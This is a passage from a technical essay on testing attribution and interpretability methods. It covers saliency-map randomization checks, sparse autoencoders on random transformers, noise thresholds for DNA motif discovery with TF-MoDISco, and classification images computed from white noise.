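where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second fraction shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With scores between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.01, the fraction is 0.04, which looks like a clear pass.

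The same formula can produce the opposite error. If the noise variance falls to 0.0001, the fraction rises to 0.82, although the patches are just as unrelated. SSIM therefore depends on both how much the scores vary and whether they agree.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this helps to explain why gradients did so well in the original test. To compare the test with another measure of quality, they replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers according to each neuron's contribution, found more influential regions than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, although they had done worse in the randomization test. They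 acknowledge that blurring is also an imperfect standard, because it gives the network unfamiliar images.

Their second objection is that while the cascade has randomized only the upper layers, the trained lower layers still pass on the same features. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map has to leave it blank before and after randomization. Strong features also tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group of channels are at least ten times as large as those in a second group of the same size. A theorem in the paper shows that random weights give the second group the larger positive total with a probability of at most about 3%. In residual networks, connections that skip a layer carry much of the signal past the random weights. The researchers found that the outputs before and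 after randomizing such a layer were still correlated, so a faithful map should also remain similar.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. For pattern-free inputs, I would also compare the maps from two trained models. Much of a map of random letters may be noise, and maps of noise pass the test easily. Low similarity between the trained and random models' maps is therefore informative only if the two trained models' maps are more similar to each other.

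### Images, text and the input multiplier

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. Neither multiplier depends on the model. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) measured the multiplier's influence by running integrated gradients with and without it. On Inception, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between maps made before and after randomization. The maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade, while those with it still showed the object.

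For text, the researchers used BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The maps from both versions of integrated gradients changed when the weights changed, and the typical cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two maps, treated as vectors) was close to zero. The researchers give two reasons. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which lacks the visible structure of an image. The usual practice is also to add up the scores over that list, so positive and negative values largely cancel.

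They conclude that maps for text are more sensitive to the weights than maps for images. Part of that difference arises because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated signed rank correlations for both, which fell to about zero for images as soon as the last layer was random, with or without the multiplier. The median for text was also close to zero. Images and text therefore differ mainly in how much of the input's visible structure remains in the map.

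One-hot DNA should behave more like text, because the multiplier is 1 for every letter present and so can't make one position brighter than another. Using a baseline brings some structure back, because positions where the baseline and the input share a letter score zero with any model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier, which takes little extra work.

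### A check from 2026

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, applied the cascade to a MobileNetV2 that identified 38 combinations of plant and disease from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. They randomized the network from the output end and compared the new maps with the originals on 40 photographs of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Layers with random weights | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
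|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects the structure of the image rather than what the classifier learned. The high values in the first two rows support this less than they seem to, because most of the trained features were still in place at that stage, and Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then keep much of its structure. The correlation fell sharply once blocks 14–17 were random, so the map depended on trained weights, though less on those in the classifier and the last block than on those in the late blocks just before them.

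The last row is the better test of whether the learned weights matter at all, and the two methods have similar results there. Some of the remaining 0.26 may come from the photographs. Each shows one leaf on a uniform background, and the SmoothGrad maps used absolute values, so even an untrained network's map could highlight the leaf in the same place as a trained network's map.

The same paper also found that SmoothGrad's highest score fell on diseased tissue, as estimated from colour, in 61.6% of the images, against about 15.6% by chance. Saini and Manikandan warn that diseased spots contrast strongly with healthy leaf, so a method that responds to the image itself would find them too. Repeating the count with the randomized network's maps would show how much of the 61.6% depends on training.

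Other recent checks show that the result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared an image model's built-in maps before and after full randomization and found a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163. The highest-scoring tenths of the maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps of positive scores easily produce this disagreement. For example, the scores (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although their order is reversed.

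*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the reverse case. After the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Unlike rank correlation, SSIM is sensitive to changes in the size of the scores even when their order stays the same.

A map may also stay similar even when the computation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats an attribution as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the path distributions of two networks. After an image transformer was randomized, its distance from the original was as large as the distance between two random networks, but one method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps. The paper accepts that the method fails at the level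 of the map. Someone who sees only the map can't use the path information lost in producing it.

### Running the comparison on DNA

The objections to the image tests suggest some precautions for a DNA model.

1. Randomize every layer, including the first. The first layer of a DNA model often contains the motif detectors, and a motif can stay visible in the map as long as they are intact.
2. Draw the random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each layer. If the new weights are much smaller, the output and the whole map may shrink towards zero.
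3. Report the size of the scores as well as their similarity. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which tested maps of the weather model Aurora, the total attribution fell almost to zero once the randomization reached the input encoder. Two empty maps can't have a meaningful rank correlation.
4. Use corrected gradients or mutagenesis, with signs. Otherwise, differences in off-simplex noise between the models will lower the similarity whether or not the learned patterns matter.
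5. For the model with shuffled labels, check that it has memorised its training data and is at chance on new data. A small network may be unable to memorise thousands of sequences and settle on a nearly constant output instead, which would give it a flat map for an uninteresting reason.
6. Compare the two training runs of the original task on the same sequences before looking at the other models.

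The last step can determine whether the comparison is worth interpreting. Sasse and colleagues' maps from two training runs agreed only moderately even on real regions of the genome, and agreement on random letters may be much lower. Suppose it is 0.10, and the correlation between the trained and randomized models' maps is 0.02. For a single sequence of 200 letters, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so one map could not reveal the difference. Averaging over 1,000 sequences reduces the error to about 0.002, or somewhat more because neighbouring scores are related, which makes the difference clear. If the two trained models agree no better than the trained and the random one, the test provides no information about learned patterns on these inputs.

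### Clothes in front of a digit classifier

In one experiment from their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues computed saliency maps of 190 Fashion MNIST images with a network trained on Fashion MNIST and with three networks trained for other tasks: one trained on MNIST digits, one trained to tell birds from dogs, and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. A picture of a shoe contains no digit, so it is out-of-distribution for the MNIST network and has almost none of the patterns that network learned, except for strokes and curves that resemble parts of digits.

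The table compares each network's maps with those of the Fashion MNIST network.

| Network | SSIM, gradient | Rank correlation, gradient | Rank correlation, SmoothGrad | Rank correlation, SmoothGrad squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.002 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

A network that had never been trained on clothes produced gradient maps with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 to those of a network trained on them, although the pixel rankings were unrelated. A few extreme scores set the range of a map, so most of the others lie in a narrow band. In patches where both maps are nearly flat, SSIM is close to 1 even if the small differences are pure noise. If 70% of the patches are like this and the rest are unrelated, with an SSIM of 0.04, the average is 0.71. Rank correlation doesn't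 rise in the same way, because it counts the order of two tiny scores as much as the order of two large ones. The earlier calibration against strong noise would not have revealed this effect on SSIM, because it didn't compare two faint maps.

Signs explain another part of the gap. The last two columns use the same SmoothGrad scores before and after squaring, which removes the signs. With the MNIST network, squaring raised the rank correlation from 0.001 to 0.37. The locations of the large scores therefore partly matched between the two networks, probably on the garment and its outline, but the pixels that raised the output did not. With the ImageNet network, the locations did not match either, although the SSIM was still 0.57.

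The researchers advise caution with visual inspection because a normal-looking map isn't evidence that the model can handle the input. Their experiment is limited, however, because Fashion MNIST images show single objects on black backgrounds. Yona and Greenfeld's objection therefore applies here too, since even a perfect method should produce maps that highlight somewhat similar locations.

### What people looked at

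The same researchers tested whether people could recognise a faulty model from its maps. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and maps from one of three methods (gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients). They rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell, and chose a reason for their answer.

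The normal model got median ratings of 4 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients. Participants rejected the model trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2, and the model with a random top layer. They also did not recommend the normal model when the pictures showed breeds it had not been trained on. In all three cases, they mainly cited the wrong breed predictions and rarely mentioned the maps. They were less certain about a model that had learned to rely on the background.

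Adebayo and colleagues point out that dog breeds may have made this strategy too easy, and that people might use the maps more in a field they don't know. The strategy can't be used on random DNA, because a random sequence has no true label to compare with the prediction. The reader therefore has no sign outside the map that the model is extrapolating. The study doesn't show how people would do without that cue. But the 30 to 40% who said that the normal model's gradient or SmoothGrad maps marked what they expected were judging whether the maps looked plausible, and the SSIM results suggest that a map can easily look plausible.

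### Random transformers with readable features

Researchers who study language models often look for features inside the network instead of scoring the input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer by passing them through a much wider layer of its own. Only a few of the wider layer's units, called latents, are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept the language model has learned.

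Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test to this tool. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix
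- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with random noise in place of its token embeddings, drawn anew for every occurrence of a token.

Heap and colleagues used a second language model to score 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, the second model read examples of text on which the latent was active and wrote a description. It then read passages with marked tokens and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to what guessing would produce. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

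These versions cover three of the four combinations of model and input: a trained model with real text, random models with real text, and a trained model with noise. Latents were readable when the input was real text, whether or not the model was trained, but not when the trained model was given noise. The structure of the text therefore seems to account for much of the score. However, the noise result follows partly from the setup. Descriptions refer to tokens, and in the noise version tokens had no consistent link to the activations, so no description could have predicted the activations well.

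Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many features that each occur rarely, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. Their experiments with small artificial networks support both possibilities without settling which matters more. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer may then describe its latents correctly, but it describes a simple property of the text.

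Earlier comparisons had favoured trained models. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the results of Heap and colleagues, who found lower scores for the random versions of the smallest model they tested. Karvonen and colleagues studied transformers that processed chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues note that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are, so random layers may have less to preserve.

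A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), randomizes the autoencoder instead of the language model. In two of its three baselines, either the encoder, which computes the latents, or the decoder, which turns them back into activations, keeps its random starting weights throughout training. If the usual quality measures reliably detect learned features, fully trained autoencoders should score much better than these baselines. Researchers can use partly random autoencoders to find results that don't depend on fully training the autoencoder, and random transformers to find those that don't depend on training the language model.

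One of Heap and colleagues' measurements did separate the trained models from the random ones, and they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or a few of them. In the trained models, the entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as it should if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Most of the random models' latents detected particular tokens, and such latents score well because they are easy to describe.

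## Setting a noise threshold from pattern-free sequences

Suppose the scores in a 21-letter stretch of a map add up to 0.55. To judge whether that is high, we need to know how often the same model and method give a total that large to a sequence with no complete pattern. The scores in maps of shuffled sequences form a null distribution, which a researcher can use to set a threshold and estimate how much noise will pass it.

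### How TF-MoDISco sets its threshold

TF-MoDISco, the program that groups high-scoring stretches into motifs, first has to decide which stretches to group. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the procedure in version 0.5.6.5:

1. Add up the importance scores in a sliding window, moving it one letter at a time.
2. Do the same for a null set, such as maps of dinucleotide-shuffled sequences.
3. Label the real windows 1 and the null windows 0, and weight the null windows so that both sets have the same total weight. With five shuffles per real sequence, each null window counts as a fifth of a window.
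4. Fit an isotonic regression, separately for positive and negative totals. It estimates the share of real windows at each score, on the assumption that this share never falls as scores become more extreme. Where the raw shares break this rule, the regression merges neighbouring scores and uses their average.
5. Put the threshold at the least extreme score where the null windows' share of the pool is down to the chosen rate.
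6. If fewer than 3% or more than 20% of the real windows pass, move the threshold until the share is within those limits.
7. In each sequence, take the passing window with the largest total (ignoring its sign), add some letters on both sides, discard windows that overlap the result by more than half, and repeat. TF-MoDISco calls the resulting stretches *seqlets*.

The developers raised the default rate from 0.05 to 0.2 because the lower rate tended to miss low-affinity seqlets even when the null distribution fitted well, according to kundajelab's release notes (*Releases*).

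### What a rate of 20% means

This example uses 50 real sequences of 220 letters and one shuffle of each. A 21-letter window fits in 200 positions in each sequence, so each set has 10,000 windows. The counts below are invented and are for the highest positive scores.

| Total score | Null windows | Real windows | Null share of the pool | Noise among real windows in this range, at most | Noise among real windows in this range or higher, at most |
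|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 2 | 178 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 8 | 112 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 30 | 120 | 20% | 25% | 9.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 50% | 23% |

Between 0.5 and 0.6, 30 of the 150 windows in the pool are null, or 20%. These 30 are known noise, so we use them only to estimate how many of the 120 real windows are also noise, then discard them. Since the full null and real sets are the same size, noise should account for at most about 30 of the real windows in this range, or 25%. In general, a null share of s in the pool corresponds to a noise share of at most s/(1 − s) among the real windows. To keep that noise share to 20%, the null share can be at most one sixth.

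The "at most" is there because some real windows contain true patterns, so fewer than 10,000 can be noise. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, writes the noise rate at a score z as

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

where p₀ is the share of all real cases that are noise, f₀ is the distribution of noise scores and f is the distribution of all real scores. Setting p₀ to 1 gives the upper bound. If 90% of the real windows are noise, we should expect 27 noise windows in the range, or 22.5%.

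The same counts can give different false discovery rates under different formulas, so a rate is hard to interpret without its formula. In proteomics, researchers match measured spectra to a database of real proteins and to a decoy database of reversed or shuffled ones. *False discovery rates in spectral identification* (Jeong, Kim and Bandeira, 2012) describes two formulas used there. One divides the number of decoy matches by the number of matches to real proteins, which would give 25% here. The other doubles the number of decoy matches and divides by the total number of matches, which would give 40%, because it counts both the 30 decoy matches and an estimated 30 false matches to real proteins.

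### Noise at the threshold and noise above it

The table's last column shows the more common kind of false discovery rate, which covers everything at or above a given score. *MotifMap*, a genome-wide search for known motifs, calculated this rate by counting the sites that scored that high with shuffled versions of a motif and dividing by the number that did with the real one.

With a limit of 25%, this method would accept every window above 0.4, because at most 23% of them are noise. But up to half of the windows between 0.4 and 0.5 could be noise, and the overall rate is low only because the windows above 0.6 contain almost none. TF-MoDISco once calculated its rate this way, and kundajelab switched to isotonic regression because windows just above the threshold could be much more likely to be noise than the average accepted window. In Efron's example of 6,033 genes tested for a link to prostate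 cancer, the rate at the boundary was about twice the average rate beyond it.

### When nobody supplies shuffled scores

Without a null set, TF-MoDISco estimates the noise from the real scores, assuming most of the small ones are noise. It finds the most common score, subtracts it from all the others, and fits one side of a Laplace distribution, on which the share of scores above x is e^(−λx). It fits a separate curve to every fifth percentile of the positive scores, from the 5th to the 95th, and keeps the curve that falls fastest. It fits another curve to the negative scores.

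For example, if half of the positive scores are below 0.10, fitting to the median gives λ = 0.693/0.10 ≈ 6.9. If 95% are below 1.2, fitting to the 95th percentile gives λ ≈ 2.5. The program keeps 6.9, which predicts that only about 0.025% of noise windows score above 1.2. Because 5% of the real scores are above 1.2, the program treats nearly all of them as signal. An earlier version often chose a curve that predicted more high scores than the data contained, which made the threshold too strict.

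The fitted curve is a poor substitute for shuffled sequences when chance partial matches are common. These matches produce many small scores and a few large ones, and a steep curve fitted to the small scores makes the large ones look like signal. Shuffled sequences also contain partial matches, so their scores include this noise. *Predicting mean ribosome load for 5'UTR of any length using deep learning* used the fitted curve with a rate of 0.15, so its rate depends on how well the curve describes the noise.

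### How the limits can override the rate

Suppose the researcher in the example asks for a rate of 5%. The range from 0.6 to 0.8 has a null share of 6.7%, so the threshold would be 0.8, and 178 windows, or 1.8%, would pass. But the program requires at least 3% of windows to pass. If no windows are strongly negative, it lowers the threshold until 300 pass. This puts the threshold just below 0.6, in the range where up to a quarter of the windows could be noise, even though the researcher asked for 5%.

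tangermeme's *Tutorial A4*, from a toolkit for analysing DNA models, shows the effect on a single random sequence of 2,000 letters with three planted motifs. TF-MoDISco's method returned 19 seqlets. The three strongest had totals of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62, and the fourth only 0.15. The tutorial blames the required minimum for the extra seqlets. They do little harm inside TF-MoDISco, which filters them later, but anyone who uses the seqlets directly has to do the filtering.

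Readers therefore can't always tell from a published rate which threshold a study used. *Selective gene expression maintains human tRNA anticodon pools during differentiation* used a rate of 0.01, and *De novo distillation of thermodynamic affinity from deep learning regulatory sequence models* used 0.05. With the default limits, either rate could trigger the minimum. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* avoided this problem by setting the limits to 0 and 100% and keeping the rate at 0.2.

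### What current versions do

The original TF-MoDISco repository now directs general users to tfmodisco-lite, a faster rewrite whose documented inputs are only sequences and their attribution scores. The large-scale runs in *ChromBPNet*, a study of models that predict DNA accessibility, did not supply a null set. The version in tangermeme's *seqlet* module has the same default rate and limits as before, but no argument for shuffled scores. These versions have to estimate noise from the observed scores.

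A researcher who wants a shuffled null can either use the original package, which has a worked example for the protein Nanog, or carry out the first five steps separately. They may also want to check in the code whether a target of 0.2 means a share of the pool or of the real windows.

Tangermeme also offers a newer method, which Schreiber (2026) describes in *Tangermeme*. It pools the scores of all positions in all sequences and calculates how often a given number of scores, drawn independently from this pool, would reach a given total. A stretch is a seqlet if its total is improbable by this calculation and so is the total of every shorter stretch inside it, down to four letters. On the tutorial's sequence, this method found the three planted motifs and two stretches with slightly negative totals. One of those two had by far the smallest p-value, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the tutorial attributes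 to estimating the negative scores from only one sequence.

Assuming that scores are independent can make noise look significant, because neighbouring scores tend to rise together around a partial match. If any two of six scores have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their sum is √2 times what it would be if they were independent. If the sums are normally distributed, a total with an apparent probability of 0.0013 then has an actual probability of about 0.017.

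Schreiber compared the two methods on 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters, each with the motif CACGTG planted in the middle. Both called seqlets besides the planted one, and TF-MoDISco's covered much more of each sequence. Schreiber acknowledges that some of the extra calls may be correct, because the motif also occurs by chance. The expected number of accidental copies is about 0.5 per sequence, or roughly 50 in the whole set.

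### When the null set doesn't match the noise

*Partial matches* can hide weak true patterns. A random sequence of 200 letters contains on average 0.86 windows that match exactly five of the six letters of TGACTC. Suppose one real sequence in five also has a working binding site with one wrong letter. The real sequences then average 1.06 such matches. If all these matches get the same score, the null share is 45%, and the working sites fail the threshold along with the accidental matches.

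This problem is visible in the null set, where the highest-scoring stretches line up into a known motif with one letter varying. Deleting them would lower the threshold, but the real sequences contain accidental matches too, and these would then pass. Evidence from outside the map is more useful. For example, an experiment that found the protein bound at a high-scoring stretch could raise the chance, before anyone sees the score, that the stretch is real. Efron shows that raising this chance from one in ten to one in two reduces a noise rate of 40% to about 7%.

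Shuffling also changes the model's output, which changes the scale of the scores. With DeepLIFT, the scores for a shuffled sequence add up to zero on average if the baselines are other shuffles of the same sequence. Suppose the output for a real sequence of 500 letters is 2 units above the average for its shuffles, because of many small effects spread along it. Each 21-letter window then scores about 0.08 higher than a null window, even if it contains no motif.

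For gradients, the mismatch can be much larger if the maps are computed from the probability instead of the logit. Han and Kim's TBP classifier had higher average outputs on random letters than on real sites. At those averages, using the probability would shrink the null scores to about an eleventh of the scale of the real ones, and far too many real windows would pass the threshold.

Processing the two sets differently has a similar effect. A later entry in kundajelab's *Releases* corrects the Nanog example, which had not normalised the scores of the shuffled sequences. A plot of both distributions usually reveals such errors. Most real windows should be noise, so the middles of the two distributions should coincide. If one is shifted or wider, the threshold is unreliable.

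*Composition* matters most when the null set consists of uniform random letters. In sequences that are 58% G and C, a six-letter word made only of those letters is 2.4 times as common as in uniform random letters. If chance matches to such a word produced the 30 null windows in the example, a null set with the right composition would have had about 73. Up to 61% of the 120 real windows could then be noise, instead of 25%. One warning sign is that the passing windows come mostly from GC-rich sequences. Comparing windows of similar GC content helps even when the null set consists of shuffled real sequences, because shuffling evens out local differences in GC content.

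Too few shuffles leave the highest scores uncertain, and the number of windows overstates how much data there is. A six-letter match lies entirely within 16 21-letter windows, so the 30 null windows between 0.5 and 0.6 could come from only two partial matches. With one match instead of two, the estimated share of noise among the real windows would have been about 13%, and with three, 40%. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2008) points out that false discovery rates remain relatively unbiased when the cases are correlated. The overlap therefore adds little bias, but it makes any single estimate less precise.

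To check how much the threshold varies, a researcher can repeatedly draw 50 of the shuffled sequences with replacement and recalculate the threshold each time. Each draw has to use whole sequences, because drawing individual windows would treat overlapping ones as independent. If the threshold varies a lot, more shuffles per sequence will make it more stable. Even when none of 100 independent shuffles exceeds a score, up to about 3% of all shuffles might still do so, at 95% confidence.

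### What passing does not establish

A window that passes the threshold scores higher than most windows in shuffled sequences, but it doesn't necessarily contain a binding site. Shuffling breaks up long repeats as well as binding sites, so if a model responds to a run of CACACA, that run can reach a score that few shuffled sequences match. Passing the threshold also doesn't mean the model learned the response in training, because some real windows may stand out from their shuffled versions even in an untrained network's maps.

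A score above the threshold also doesn't show that a pattern-free input contains a hidden pattern. In the example, 40 null windows scored above 0.5. If each partial match accounts for about 16 of them, they come from two or three of the 50 shuffles. Roughly one pattern-free sequence in twenty would have a peak above the threshold, and a researcher who mapped 1,000 such sequences could collect about 50 convincing examples. Mutagenesis might confirm every one, because the model does respond to partial matches.

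## Using many random inputs to find and test learned patterns

Chance partial matches to a learned pattern make it harder to set a threshold, but they also help reveal the pattern. Each match shifts the model's output slightly, so the random inputs with the highest outputs tend to share letters with the pattern. Averaging those inputs shows which letters they have in common.

Suppose the toy model, with its pattern TGACTC and b = 4.5, takes inputs of only six letters. Of the 4,096 possible inputs, only TGACTC and the 18 words that differ from it by one letter give a positive output. At every position, 16 of these 19 inputs have the pattern's letter, and each of the other three letters appears once. Averaging the 19 therefore gives TGACTC, with each of its letters at 84%, compared with 25% over all inputs. The 18 incomplete words alone would give 83%, so together they show the right pattern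 even though each has a wrong letter.

### The classification image

Albert Ahumada introduced this kind of averaging to vision research in 1996 to find out what people look for in an image. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* describes a later experiment in which psychologists showed people only white noise. The participants firmly believed they saw a letter S in it, and the psychologists used their responses to reconstruct the shape the participants had in mind.

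Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. In the standard experiment with two signals, each trial adds noise to one of them, and the observer decides which one is there. If n̄ˢʳ is the average noise over all trials with signal s and response r, the classification image is

c = (n̄¹² + n̄²²) − (n̄¹¹ + n̄²¹)

This is the average noise that led to response 2 minus the average noise that led to response 1, summed over the two signals. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recommends subtracting averages rather than sums, since one response may be much more common than the other. With pure noise there is no signal, so the formula reduces to c = n̄₂ − n̄₁, where the subscript is the response.

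To see why c resembles what the observer looks for, suppose the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and gives response 2 if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a template, w. Any noise image is the sum of a part proportional to w and a remainder perpendicular to w, and only the first part affects the response. If the pixels are independent Gaussian noise with equal variance, the remainder is statistically independent of the first part. The remainder therefore averages to zero in both groups, so the difference between the group averages is a multiple of w.

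The observer doesn't need a sharp threshold. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives the same result for a nerve cell whose probability of firing rises with the match between the image and the cell's filter. Neuroscientists call the average image before a spike the spike-triggered average, and they call the general method reverse correlation.

### What an average leaves out

A classification image is a first-order description. It gives one number per pixel or letter and does not show which features have to occur together. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls the linear template a strong assumption and warns that the classification image may be distorted where that assumption fails.

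Averaging the noise images that excite a cell fails badly when the cell responds equally to a pattern and its negative, such as a light bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a light one. For every noise image that excites the cell, the reversed image excites it just as much, so the two cancel in the average. In a simulation in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the average had a correlation of only 0.061 with such a cell's true filter. Comparing variances solves this problem because the images that excite the cell vary more along its filter than noise images in general do. A search for the direction with the largest difference in variance recovered the filter with a correlation of 0.989.

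DNA has a similar problem, because many models respond to a motif on either strand. On the opposite strand, TGACTC reads GAGTCA. If the six-letter toy model responds to both, T and G each make up about 45% of the first letters among inputs with a positive output, G and A each make up about 45% of the second letters, and the other positions are split the same way. The average looks like one loose pattern with two possible letters at every position, which fits 64 words, although only two of them are complete patterns. Counting pairs of letters would separate the two versions, because inputs that start with T usually continue with G, and those that start with G usually continue with A.

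Averaging loses more information when the pattern's position varies. In random sequences of 200 letters, a partial match can occur anywhere. If we average the letters at each position across the sequences with a positive output, T and C each make up about 25.1% in the middle of the sequence, and A and G about 24.9%. This difference reflects only that TGACTC has two Ts and two Cs but one A and one G. To recover the pattern, we have to align the high-scoring stretches before averaging, as TF-MoDISco does, or count how often each short word occurs in sequences with high outputs.

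Sharpee, Rust and Bialek point out in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that both the average and the comparison of variances give rigorous results only for Gaussian inputs. With natural images, the average can give the wrong filter even for a cell that uses only one filter. Their alternative searches iteratively for the direction along which the inputs that trigger a response differ most from all inputs, measured in bits of information. It works with any distribution of inputs, but is more complicated than taking an average.

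### One million noise images

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits to an accuracy of 99.2%. They gave it one million white-noise images of 28 × 28 pixels and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. They could easily recognise the averages for 0 to 7. When they fed the averages back to the network, it assigned each one to the expected digit except the average for 8, which it classified as a 2.

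The network had classified most of the noise as 8. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. This imbalance alone could explain the poor template for 8. If 90% of the noise falls into one class, the average for that class is almost the average of all the noise, and it deviates from that overall average only one ninth as much as the average of the remaining images does. The class that the network defaults to without evidence is therefore the hardest to study this way.

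Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages contain by using them as templates in a classifier. They multiplied each test image by each template, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the digit with the highest total. The table compares this with two other sources of templates. Chance accuracy is 10% in every row.

| Templates | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| MNIST, noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
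| MNIST, noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| MNIST, average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| MNIST, the weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, noise averages from a convolutional network | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, average training image of each class | 28.7% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its behaviour is close to what the derivation assumes. Its noise averages did not look like digits, but when used as templates they classified almost twice as many digits correctly as the convolutional network's averages, which did look like digits. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does. Even if they are right, someone choosing between the two sets of templates by eye would have picked the less informative one. The templates for the CIFAR-10 photographs also did not resemble their classes, although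 they classified images at more than twice the chance rate.

These accuracies measure how much the templates reveal about digits, not how well they describe the network. Using the templates to predict the network's output on new noise images would test that more directly. The gap between 25.8% and 99.2% does show that a first-order description of the network's response to noise captures little of its ability on real digits. Even for logistic regression, the averages recovered only part of what the weights contain. The argument for two responses applies only approximately when ten classes compete for each image, and the averages for rare classes are noisy.

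The results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, were much weaker. Borji and Lin tested several existing networks with a million structured noise images built from small wave patterns. The best templates, from ResNet-152, identified 0.18% of 50,000 photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. ResNet-152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. DenseNet-201 assigned noise images to only two classes, so its templates could identify at most about 0.2% of the photographs. The noise images were 32 pixels wide, much smaller than the networks' training images, which were 224 pixels wide.

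Structured noise can reduce the number of images needed. On MNIST, Borji and Lin's white-noise averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images. With noise from a lightly trained image generator, about 100 were enough. But the generator was trained on MNIST and its images contained faint digits, so some of the digit shapes in the averages could come from the generator instead of the classifier.

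The clearest evidence that such averages can reveal a learned pattern comes from experiments in which researchers planted one. Borji and Lin put a small x in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images as ones. The trained network classified clean digits nearly perfectly, so its accuracy did not reveal the planted pattern, but the noise averages had a strong signal in that corner. The average gradient over the training images showed a similar but less distinct patch.

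### What stays the same whatever the noise

We can also average the model's responses instead of its inputs, to measure how much of the response is the same for every noise image. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, did this for DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of vision models that learn from unlabelled images. They gave each model eight white-noise images and recorded its internal features for every patch of each image. They averaged the responses to four of the images and to the other four separately, then measured the overlap between the two averages relative to the strength of a single response. An overlap of 1 means the model responds identically to all noise, and 0 means no part of the response recurs across images.

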